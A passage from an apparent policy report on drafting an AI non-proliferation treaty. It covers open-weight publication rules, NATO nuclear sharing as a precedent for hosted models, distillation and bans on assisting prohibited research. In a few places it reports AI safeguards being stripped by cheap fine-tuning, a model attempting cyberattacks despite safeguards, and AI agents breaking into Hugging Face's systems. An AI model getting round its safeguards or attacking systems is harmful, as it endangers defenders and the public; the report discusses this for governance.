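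A few months could still be useful. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In the example with an outsider like Amazon, that time grows from 64 days to 175. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026 that strained emergency responders. More time would help them repair software, but it would do less against a danger that defenders cannot repair, such as a model that makes a biological weapon much easier to build.

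### The case for open weights, and the replies

AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. Users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them without fear that the provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. Open-weight models also add price competition. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, against an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a treaty banned publication, Chinese developers could still compete on price by hosting their models themselves, but other companies could no longer host new models from those developers.

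In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. People who lose lawful access turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers that regulators cannot see. Others become more dependent on a few foreign cloud companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offer the graphics chips used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52.

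The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for dependence. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not what would happen if developers stopped publishing frontier weights. If no developer published the weights, smugglers could get them only through theft or leaks.

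Gomes is more persuasive about countries that cannot train large models. But Gomes acknowledges that these countries mostly need models small enough for the hardware they have. Mozilla gives similar examples: a model that runs on a phone and diagnoses disease in cassava leaves for East African farmers, and speech models for te reo Māori. A clause limited to the most capable systems would not cover any of these models. It would still hurt their users indirectly, because developers often use large open-weight models to train small ones.

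Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable to the same tampering. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and less than $0.20. That weakens any claim that hosted models are safe. But a provider can close its fine-tuning service or ban a customer, while Moonshot has no such control over someone who has already downloaded Kimi.

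People who defend computer systems disagree about whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI replies that hospitals cannot change their methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) supports Papadatos. It describes how an open-weight model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack.

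People who want to be able to halt AI development object to open weights mainly because nobody can reverse a release. Barnett and colleagues conclude that most plans for a halt depend on restricting open release, because models may be impossible to control once they have spread. They see no technological obstacle to such restrictions, but they give their lowest readiness rating to controls built into chips, the alternative Gomes favours. The obstacle to limiting publication is political. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

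Article I's wording is too broad for model weights because it would block useful research. Under a ban on transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", a developer could not give weights to a government testing institute or a university, even under strict security. A treaty should explicitly allow such access so that the people best placed to find faults in the models can examine them.

### Ways to draft a rule on publication

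Drafters could avoid forbidding every future release by setting a capability limit, requiring a test before release, delaying publication, or exempting weights that are already public. The table applies these options to Kimi K3.1 Pro, using a 50% limit on Moonshot's hacking test and a six-month delay as examples.

| Rule | Was the November release lawful? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability limit | No, at 81% | Users can train the model further after release |
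| Limit set by the best weights already public | Yes, because V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% | Every stronger release raises the limit |
| Test before release | Depends on the result | Inspectors need the weights and time to study them |
| Six-month delay | No, not until 1 March 2027 | Little help against dangers that defenders cannot fix |
| Exemption for weights already public | Yes, if the treaty takes effect later | Leaves existing risks in place |

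A capability limit comes closest to the purpose of the clause. It would have allowed the release of Kimi K3, at 33.3%, but not its successor. Barnett and colleagues think defining such limits still needs significant work. Inspectors would also have to test models with their safeguards removed, because anyone with the weights can remove them. The limit should be absolute, rather than rising with the best public weights as in the January 2025 US rule.

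Testing before release has a partial precedent in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed reports that the agencies could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 failed to take control of Chrome's JavaScript engine in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

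The agencies had no power to delay the release. A treaty test would need that power and secure access to the weights, so that testers could see what further training would do to the model. The developer would have to trust the inspectors with its most valuable file, but it would have little to lose because it was about to publish the file anyway. This makes inspection easier for a model about to be published than for a closed one.

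Open-weight developers would accept a delay more easily than a permanent ban. Moonshot already accepts part of the reasoning, since according to Maier it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. It defended releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by stating that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A six-month rule, counted from the first public closed model of equal capability, would have postponed the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by nearly four months. Under such a rule, a developer could never publish a model while it was ahead of all closed ones, because the six months would not have started. The rule would also eventually allow the release of even the most dangerous models, so a treaty would have to combine it with a capability limit.

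Any of these rules needs an exemption for weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption should list the models that were public on a fixed date. If it were open-ended, publishing a model unlawfully would make every later transfer of it lawful, so a developer could exempt its own model by breaching the treaty once. Under a treaty signed today with a fixed list, people could still lawfully share Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not a successor that Moonshot published in breach of the treaty. Platforms such as Hugging Face would have to take that successor down.

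## NATO nuclear sharing as a precedent for hosted AI models

NATO has shared nuclear weapons since the 1950s in much the way that a developer shares a hosted model. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries that have none of their own, and allied pilots train to drop them. Under Article I of the NPT, this is lawful only if the allies receive neither a weapon nor "control over" one. Governments have argued for decades about whether the practice meets that condition, as they would over hosted AI.

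### American bombs and allied aircraft

*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) dates the arrival of the first American nuclear weapons in Europe to September 1954. By 1960 there were thousands. About 100 B61 bombs remain, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to Majnemer (2025). In a war, allied aircraft would deliver some of them and American forces in Europe would deliver the rest.

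American troops guard the bombs in vaults on the air bases. Each bomb also has a Permissive Action Link, a lock that stops anyone from arming it without the right code. Before an allied crew could use one, the US president would have to release it to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American. Until then, a Belgian pilot has an aircraft, training and a place in the war plan, but no bomb. In Alberque's account of the original arrangements, the weapon comes under NATO's control after the release.

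The allies also help to plan nuclear operations through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The alliance set it up in December 1966 in place of a more ambitious American scheme, the Multilateral Force, which would have been a nuclear force shared among the allies. Moscow feared that this force would give West Germany some control over the use of nuclear weapons. Officials called joint weapons the "hardware" solution and joint planning the "software" solution, and West Germany eventually settled for joint planning.

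### The words the negotiators removed

American and Soviet officials drafted Articles I and II together in New York in late September 1966. The Soviet side wanted to forbid "participation in" nuclear arrangements, "access" to nuclear weapons and their "emplacement" on allied territory. It also wanted to forbid giving allies information on how to use the weapons, which would have ended the training of allied crews. It dropped all these demands in exchange for a ban on transfers through a group of states, which ruled out the Multilateral Force. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, also accepted that the treaty would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them.

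The dropped word "access" best describes what customers of a hosted model receive. The negotiators distinguished access from control and prohibited only the transfer of control. If an AI treaty borrowed Article I's wording, a provider's lawyers could cite this history to argue that hosted use is lawful. Drafters who wanted to forbid hosted use would have to restore "access" to the text.

West Germany still wanted to know what the text allowed. The United States answered in a document of 28 April 1967, which Alberque reprints. According to the first answer, the treaty deals "only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted", and it bars the transfer of bombs and warheads, or of control over them, but not of delivery systems. According to the second, the treaty does not cover joint planning as long as it involves no transfer of weapons or of control over them.

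According to the third answer, stationing bombs on allied soil involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty "would no longer be controlling". This addresses the weakest point in the American case, because an allied crew flying a live bomb to its target certainly seems to have received a nuclear weapon.

The last answer would let a future European federation that ran its own defence and foreign policy inherit the nuclear status of a member such as France. If an AI treaty had the same rule, two dozen countries could become a single frontier AI state by forming a political union.

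### How far the American reading binds anyone else

The American delegation gave the answers to its Soviet counterpart on the day they were dated. The Soviet delegation made no comment and did not raise NATO's arrangements again during the negotiations. The American government had wanted the Soviets to stay silent, because Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought that an open contradiction on a crucial point would leave no real treaty. The answers went before the Senate on 9 July 1968, more than a week after the treaty opened for signature. IEER (2000) points out that most of the countries that signed on the first day had not had a chance to read them.

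Alberque concludes that the superpowers wrote the treaty's text so that NATO's practice would fit it. PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from a Russian research institute, disputes this and finds in the archives only a tacit agreement not to question the American reading in public. Alberque has the better case on stationing, training and planning, because the Soviet negotiators gave up the wording that would have banned them. The wartime exception has a weaker basis, because the two sides agreed only privately that the treaty would not deal with general war, and most other parties accepted only the text, which leaves this out.

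Many of those parties have since objected to nuclear sharing, although they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 with the bombs still in Europe. Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* sets out their case that stationing weapons and training local crews amounts to transfer, and that a share in decisions about the weapons amounts to control. NATO governments reply that a weapon is transferred only when it is in another state and that state has control of it.

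The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long called on nuclear-weapon states to give up nuclear sharing under any kind of security arrangement. China told the 2022 review conference that NATO's practice violated the treaty. Russia was silent for decades, but in 2015 it accused the United States and its allies of violating Articles I and II when allied servicemen train with nuclear weapons and join in planning. Soviet negotiators had agreed in 1966 to leave both activities out of the treaty.

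Russia then did much the same. In 2023 it trained Belarusian crews and announced in June that it had begun moving nuclear weapons to Belarus. President Putin promised that Russia would keep control of them, and pointed out that the United States had done this for decades. Training the crews was a violation by the standard Russia applied to NATO in 2015 but lawful by the American standard of 1967, which makes it hard for Washington to object on legal grounds. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023) condemned both deployments and proposed that the parties vote on whether the treaty allows sharing.

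The 2026 review conference did not settle the dispute over nuclear sharing. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that several states criticised the American deployments and possible new sharing arrangements, while Western European governments defended theirs as compatible with the letter of the treaty. NATO also said that its arrangements were older than the treaty (The Brussels Times, *NATO defends nuclear deterrence while blasting Russia and China*, 2026). The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the dispute over Iran.

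Hayashi's *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited* finds that states accept the American reading of the NPT less firmly now than they did at first. Like NATO nuclear sharing, hosted AI would predate the treaty governing it, and governments that sell or depend on it would claim that existing practice must be lawful. Drafters could prevent a similar dispute later by stating in the treaty which kinds of hosting are allowed.

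### Five parts of control over a model

Control over a stationed bomb depends almost entirely on the president's decision to release it. With an AI model, different people can have different parts of control at the same time: holding the weights, running the model, and being able to stop it, change it, or see what users do with it. The table shows who has each part in four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Holds the weights | Runs the model | Can stop it | Can change it | Sees its use |
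|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over a network | Provider | Provider, at the user's request | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Customer fine-tuning on the provider's machines | Provider | Provider, at the customer's request | Provider | Provider, and customer within limits | Provider |
| Sealed weights in a foreign state's data centre | Host has the machines, provider has the key | Host | Host; provider too if the key expires | Provider, if the host installs updates | Usually only the host |
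| Full copy with contractual limits | Recipient, as well as provider | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |

Under the definition suggested earlier, a transfer occurs when the recipient can copy or run the weights without the holder's continuing consent. Providing a full copy is therefore a transfer, but providing network access is not.

Fine-tuning is not a transfer either, because the customer loses access to the altered model when the provider closes the account. But a customer can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, as researchers did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A treaty that permitted hosted access would therefore need to make providers test the altered models or limit what customers may change.

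Sealed weights are the closest equivalent to a bomb on an allied base. The encrypted file sits on the host's premises, and the provider releases the key only to processors verified as genuine and unmodified. The key serves the same purpose as the Permissive Action Link. No transfer has taken place if the key expires every month, because the host needs the provider's continuing consent to run the model. But a key that never expires lets the host run the model indefinitely, which makes the arrangement a transfer even though the host cannot copy the file.

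The seal is also weaker than the protection around a bomb. American troops guard the B61s, but a host government controls the servers in its own building. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host government has. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to structured access, meaning controlled access for selected users, but they give their lowest readiness rating to models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. Inspectors could accept network access today, but should assume that a determined host might open a sealed copy.

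### Recent deals

A provider can offer the same hosted model to different customers on different terms. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. A treaty rule based only on the weights would treat the two alike, so a rule on hosted access would also have to cover safeguards and the choice of customers.

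American companies have also sold hosted AI to whole countries. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, and the programme's first project, in the United Arab Emirates, combined a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with a plan to offer ChatGPT nationwide. If OpenAI runs its models there itself, the site is an OpenAI data centre abroad and the Emirates receive only access to the models. Renting the site's chips to others for training raises separate problems under supply clauses.

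In September 2025, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for public employees in Germany. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud was to run it in German data centres, using Microsoft technology. Whether this counts as a transfer depends on details that such announcements rarely give, above all who has the keys and whether OpenAI can withdraw the model.

Google goes further by letting customers run its Gemini models on a version of its cloud built for networks with no outside connection. A NATO agency bought this kind of cloud in November 2025. Customers choose it because the supplier cannot watch them or cut them off, but that lack of control also makes the arrangement look more like a transfer. An expiring key could restore the supplier's power to stop the model, but someone would have to carry each new key into the building.

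The clearest example of the fullest kind of handover is domestic. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A non-transfer clause would not normally stop a company from supplying its own government. Supplying the model to a British laboratory under the same contract would be a transfer unless OpenAI could switch the model off.

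### A benefit in peacetime

An ally in NATO's arrangement gets deterrence in peacetime but can use the bomb only in a war, whereas the foreign user of a hosted model can use it every day. A ministry that uses a hosted model to write software, analyse intelligence or do AI research gets most of what it would gain from having the model's weights, except independence and privacy.

How much this matters depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Hosting is a good answer if the main danger is that terrorists will misuse a model or that a state will strip out its safeguards, because the provider can monitor use and refuse requests. The NPT+ of Emery-Xu and colleagues would depend on that control if it gave outsiders hosted access. Hosting does much less if the danger is that more countries will be able to build superintelligence, because a model that does AI research can help a foreign laboratory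 towards its own frontier system without anyone moving the weights. A non-transfer clause would not cover that help, so a ban on assistance would have to.

The wartime exception is also a poor model for AI. A bomb released to an ally is gone once the ally drops it, and the United States can take back any that remain unused. If a government gave an ally the weights of a frontier model during a war, the ally would still have them, and any copies, after the war. An AI treaty should state that its ban on transfer continues in wartime. Governments might still break the ban during a war, but the transfer would remain a violation afterwards.

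### Learning from a model's answers

A customer of a hosted model can pass on some of its ability to a second model without access to the hosted model's weights, whereas a pilot who trains with a dummy bomb doesn't learn how to make a real one. The customer does this by distillation, which means sending the hosted model many questions and training the second model to produce similar answers.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own model R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, which is about twenty times larger. The same small model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and reward, without R1's answers.

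Distillation is also much harder to notice than theft of the weights. If each of the 800,000 answers were 5,000 tokens long, they would total 4 billion tokens, or about 16 gigabytes. A thief stealing a model with a trillion parameters would have to move about a terabyte, roughly sixty times as much. Spread over a thousand accounts and three months, the 800,000 questions would come to about nine per account per day, which looks like ordinary use.

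The method has limits. The second model has to be fairly capable already, usually remains weaker than the first, and improves mainly on the kinds of question the customer asked. Providers can also hide a model's reasoning and show only its conclusions, which leaves less to train on. Their terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

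A treaty could forbid parties to acquire a controlled model by distilling another party's model without consent, and require providers to verify large customers and look for linked accounts. This would be more sensible than calling distillation a transfer, which would make every answer a partial breach. But these duties work only where the provider can see how customers use the model. If the host had a sealed copy on a disconnected network, it could collect as many answers as its chips could produce without anyone outside knowing. Giving the host this privacy therefore removes much of the treaty's protection against distillation.

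### When a government refuses a model it does not fully control

West Germany accepted nuclear bombs that only an American president could release, because it would otherwise have had none. Buyers of AI have more choice, and in 2026 the US government rejected a model because an American company had a say in how it was used. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they had used special versions called Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The contract prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded it as a supply chain risk.

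Two courts then examined how much control Anthropic still had. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company had no back door into Claude once the government had deployed it. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, and its two restrictions were "purely contractual". Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read them, and the system that produced them could not intervene. Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

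On the five-part test, the Pentagon had nearly everything that matters in daily operation. It ran the model, could stop it, and was the only party that could see how it was used. The government's remaining worry was future software updates, which its lawyer argued Anthropic might use to interfere with military operations, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Judge Lin asked why somebody who questioned how things work would be suspected of building in a "kill switch".

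The D.C. Circuit took the worry more seriously. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld a parallel exclusion on 25 September. They relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and found that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one such case in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. It concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

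The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law on appeal covers manipulation by "any person". The majority on appeal held that motive was irrelevant under the second law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant only deceptive acts by hostile actors. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could make any supplier that enforces its licence terms a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that the court probably will.

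Whatever the full court decides, the case shows that a provider can shape a model before delivery, and that the restrictions it trains in remain after it loses access to the machine. A Permissive Action Link is also built in beforehand, but its owner can open it with a code and everyone knows what it blocks, whereas nobody can list in advance every request that a trained model will refuse. The Pentagon was dealing with a company under American law. A foreign government would have to worry about both the company and the US government, which could order the company to change or withdraw the model.

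This is a problem for any treaty that offers hosted access instead of weights. An expiring key keeps a sealed model from counting as a transfer, but it also lets a foreign supplier shut off the host's model. Countries with enough money may then prefer to build their own models or use open-weight ones, even if these are weak, and the treaty would lose the members it most needs.

NATO eased a similar problem by letting allies take part in nuclear planning. An AI treaty could give host countries a say in updates, let them test each new version before installing it, and require providers to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model. The notice period would reassure a hospital system or an army that depended on the model, but it would also give the host several months to distil the model before losing access.

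## Bans on assistance applied to AI research, teaching and hiring

A hosted model can help a foreign laboratory do AI research without anyone handing over its weights, so a treaty can prevent that help only by banning assistance. Under Article VIII, paragraph 4 of the MIRI draft, parties "must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research". The paragraph's examples are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Universities routinely do most of these things, so how much the ban covers depends on which research the coalition prohibits and on what "assist" means.

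### The research that the MIRI draft restricts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts research only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Four kinds of work fall under this heading:

- better ways to train general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed
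- ways to spread training over scattered machines, if they would let developers avoid monitored facilities or the training limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design is on the list partly because efficient chips draw less power, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

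The Research Controls division of the coalition's technical body sorts restricted research into two grades. Parties must monitor "controlled" research and open it to the division's review. They may not carry out "prohibited" research, and must stop anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. The ban on assistance applies only to the prohibited grade, so a professor could lawfully teach a controlled method until the division reclassified it as prohibited. Researchers can ask the division for a ruling, which would help because few could tell in advance whether a result would "dramatically" reduce computation.

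The earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has almost the same paragraph on assistance but applies it to much more research. It restricts any change in how developers create frontier models that would improve the models' capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. This would include a training method that only made chatbots cheaper to run. It also covers training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning, with no exception for applications. A logician improving a rule-based theorem prover would have to ask the agency whether the work was banned or only controlled. The later version can also cover other paradigms, but only if the work seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

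Paragraph 4 lists many verbs because people can divide research between countries. In the drafters' example, a company in one country hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each government could otherwise argue that the research took place somewhere else. The paragraph makes the first country responsible for the funding and the third for hosting the chips.

The wording does not quite achieve this. Paragraph 3 requires each party to stop prohibited research by anyone in its jurisdiction, but paragraph 4 forbids assistance only by the parties themselves. If a private investor paid for a project abroad, the investor's government could argue that it had not assisted anyone. Under the drafters' notes, each state is responsible for preventing the separate activities, and the article should include this responsibility.

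### How nuclear negotiators dealt with assistance

In September 1967, Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, tried to close the same gap in the NPT by proposing that each nuclear-weapon state ensure that no person or company under its jurisdiction took part in anything Article I forbids (Shaker 2016, a history of the negotiations). The United States and the Soviet Union refused. The American delegate argued that US law kept work on nuclear weapons under government control, so promises by governments were enough. That argument would not work for AI, because companies do most of the research.

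Egypt also wanted to forbid non-nuclear-weapon states from helping one another get nuclear weapons. The superpowers answered that such help would already violate the treaty, because it would suggest that the helper wanted a weapon for itself. This argument was weak even in 1967 and would be weaker for AI, because a country might sell research services simply for the money.

Taken literally, the phrase "not in any way to assist" would have ended the peaceful exchange that Article IV promises, because, as Shaker observes, almost any international nuclear assistance is potentially useful to a weapons programme. The negotiators relied on safeguards to reconcile the ban with the exchange. A government may build a reactor abroad and train its operators because inspectors can check that the uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. American amendments of March 1966 would also have forbidden help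 with preparations for making a weapon, but the final text leaves preparations out.

The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* points out that states must exercise their Article IV right in conformity with Articles I and II, so Article IV does not override the ban. But governments disagreed about which help counted as peaceful. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that nobody could write a complete definition of "manufacture". He said that evidence that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would point to a breach, as would making a component that could be used only in one. The Dutch government told the UN General Assembly that year that suppliers could refuse knowledge, materials or equipment only once it was clear that the recipient would use them for weapons.

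In the 1970s, critics of plutonium exports argued for a stricter reading, under which supplying a country with material that brought it within days of a bomb was assistance, even if the sale was for peaceful purposes and under inspection. American policy later moved some way towards this view. According to New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, the US view is that suppliers should withhold help if they believe it would facilitate proliferation.

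AI research has no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to follow. Large chip clusters come closest, but the estimate Scher cites suggests many innovations need too few chips for inspectors to notice. A government that let its universities teach a powerful training method could not rely on inspectors to check what students did with it. The definition of assistance therefore matters more for AI than it did for reactors.

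### Whether assistance depends on purpose, knowledge or effect

International law already has a general rule on helping another state to break the law, Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the rule is part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) divides the rule into four conditions: a state must give help, the help must be sufficiently connected to the wrongful act, the helping state must have the required state of mind, and the act must also be unlawful if that state committed it.

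Lawyers disagree most about the state of mind that Article 16 requires of the assisting state. Its text requires "knowledge of the circumstances", but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must act "with a view to" facilitating the wrong, which seems to require purpose. Commentators generally accept that practical certainty counts as knowledge. During the negotiations, the Netherlands proposed covering a state that "should have known", but the Commission did not adopt this.

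The help must also contribute significantly, although it need not be essential. In Moynihan's example, a state meets this standard if it lends an airbase where foreign aircraft refuel on the way to an illegal attack. A state that gives a foreign police force ten jeeps for traffic control probably does not, even if this frees other jeeps for use in human rights violations against a rebel group.

Article 16 could not replace the MIRI draft's own ban on assistance. It applies only if the recipient's act is wrongful, and a country that never joined the agreement would not breach it by doing prohibited research. Article 16 also does not cover mere encouragement, or assistance with a wrongful act that never takes place.

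A closer model is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans. *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note from the International Committee of the Red Cross, interprets these words as requiring a significant contribution, made with either purpose or knowledge. Sweden proposed adding "intentionally", but the other negotiators rejected it. A state has knowledge if it is reasonably certain that its conduct could contribute significantly to the banned activity. If it sold enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme, for instance, others could infer that it knew. Unlike under Article 16, a state can break this ban even if the recipient never does anything forbidden.

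Paragraph 4 of the MIRI draft mentions neither purpose nor knowledge. A tribunal might infer a requirement of knowledge, as the ICRC does for the 2017 treaty, or it might treat every item on the list as a breach in itself. Its reading could decide whether a university was at fault for a former student's later career.

### What export controls do about know-how

Intangible technology transfer is the legal term for passing on know-how without goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls cover both technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting, but only for equipment on its lists. A course on building a particular centrifuge needs a licence, while a lecture on the physics of rotating gases does not. The controls exempt basic scientific research, defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical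 aim.

This division works fairly well in nuclear engineering, because knowing the physics is not enough to build a working centrifuge. Machine learning has no such clear separation. A paper on a new training method often both reports a discovery and provides a usable recipe, sometimes with the code. If a treaty copied the exemption, researchers could claim it for much of the work that Article VIII is meant to stop.

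The MIRI draft cites the American rule on deemed exports as a possible way to carry out its ban. The rule covers sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States, so a laboratory in California may need a licence before it shows controlled chip technology to an engineer from India on a temporary visa. The rule exempts permanent residents, teaching a course listed in a university's catalogue, and university research whose results the scientists are free to publish.

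Deemed-export rules therefore do not cover much of the teaching and publishing that paragraph 4 mentions. They also depend on nationality. An American who taught prohibited research to another American in California would export nothing, but the teaching could still violate the MIRI agreement. Governments would need new laws covering the subject matter itself, and existing licence offices could at most help to administer them.

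The United States separately controls help from its own people. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they only service foreign-made machines. The Dutch company ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The rule depends on what the person knows, but US export law defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. This is broader than Article 16 and makes it harder to avoid responsibility by not asking questions.

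### How centrifuge know-how left the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan's career is the best-known case of nuclear know-how leaking through an ordinary job. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner in 1972. In 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, Khan spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He also wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help.

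Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 and took charge of its enrichment project the next year. He had designs, experience and the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought the parts it could not make, including special steel tubes from the Netherlands, vacuum valves from Switzerland and electrical inverters from Britain. Suppliers could sell many of these parts legally because export lists covered complete centrifuges better than their components. The project was enriching uranium by the end of the decade, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

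Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also gave Libya a bomb design. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and Khan confessed on television a few months later. Investigators also found electronic weapon designs on the network's computers, and nobody could establish how many copies existed. AI weights and training code would present the same difficulty from the start.

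The Netherlands did not intend to help Pakistan get nuclear weapons, but how much it knew is less clear. Dutch officials had become suspicious of Khan by 1975, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work. Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. If that is true, the Dutch were aware of a risk, but Article 16 requires practical certainty. A test based on effect alone would find that the Netherlands gave decisive assistance, even though it was the victim of the theft. Article I of the NPT did not apply in any case, because the Netherlands is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

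Pakistan still needed factories, uranium and several years to use what Khan had taken, but a laboratory that hired an AI researcher could test an idea within days on chips it already owned. But one researcher seldom knows everything that goes into a frontier model, and few people know the most. The MIRI draft estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and quotes the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Hiring one of these people could pass on more than publication does, because an experienced researcher also knows which ideas failed.

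### Five acts under three tests

Suppose a laboratory abroad is secretly doing prohibited research, and five people or organisations help it in different ways. A helper meets the purpose test if they meant to advance the research, and the knowledge test if they knew, or were practically certain, that their help would advance it. A helper meets the effect test if they contributed significantly, whatever they intended or knew.

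| Act | Purpose | Knowledge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist publishes a method that cuts training computation to a fifth, and the laboratory uses it | No | No | Yes |
| A professor teaches a standard machine-learning course to a student who later works there | No | No | No, too remote |
| An engineer takes a job there and learns of the secret project a month later | No | Only after the first month | Yes |
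| A technician services chip-making machines that she knows the laboratory's supplier uses for prohibited research | No | Yes | Yes |
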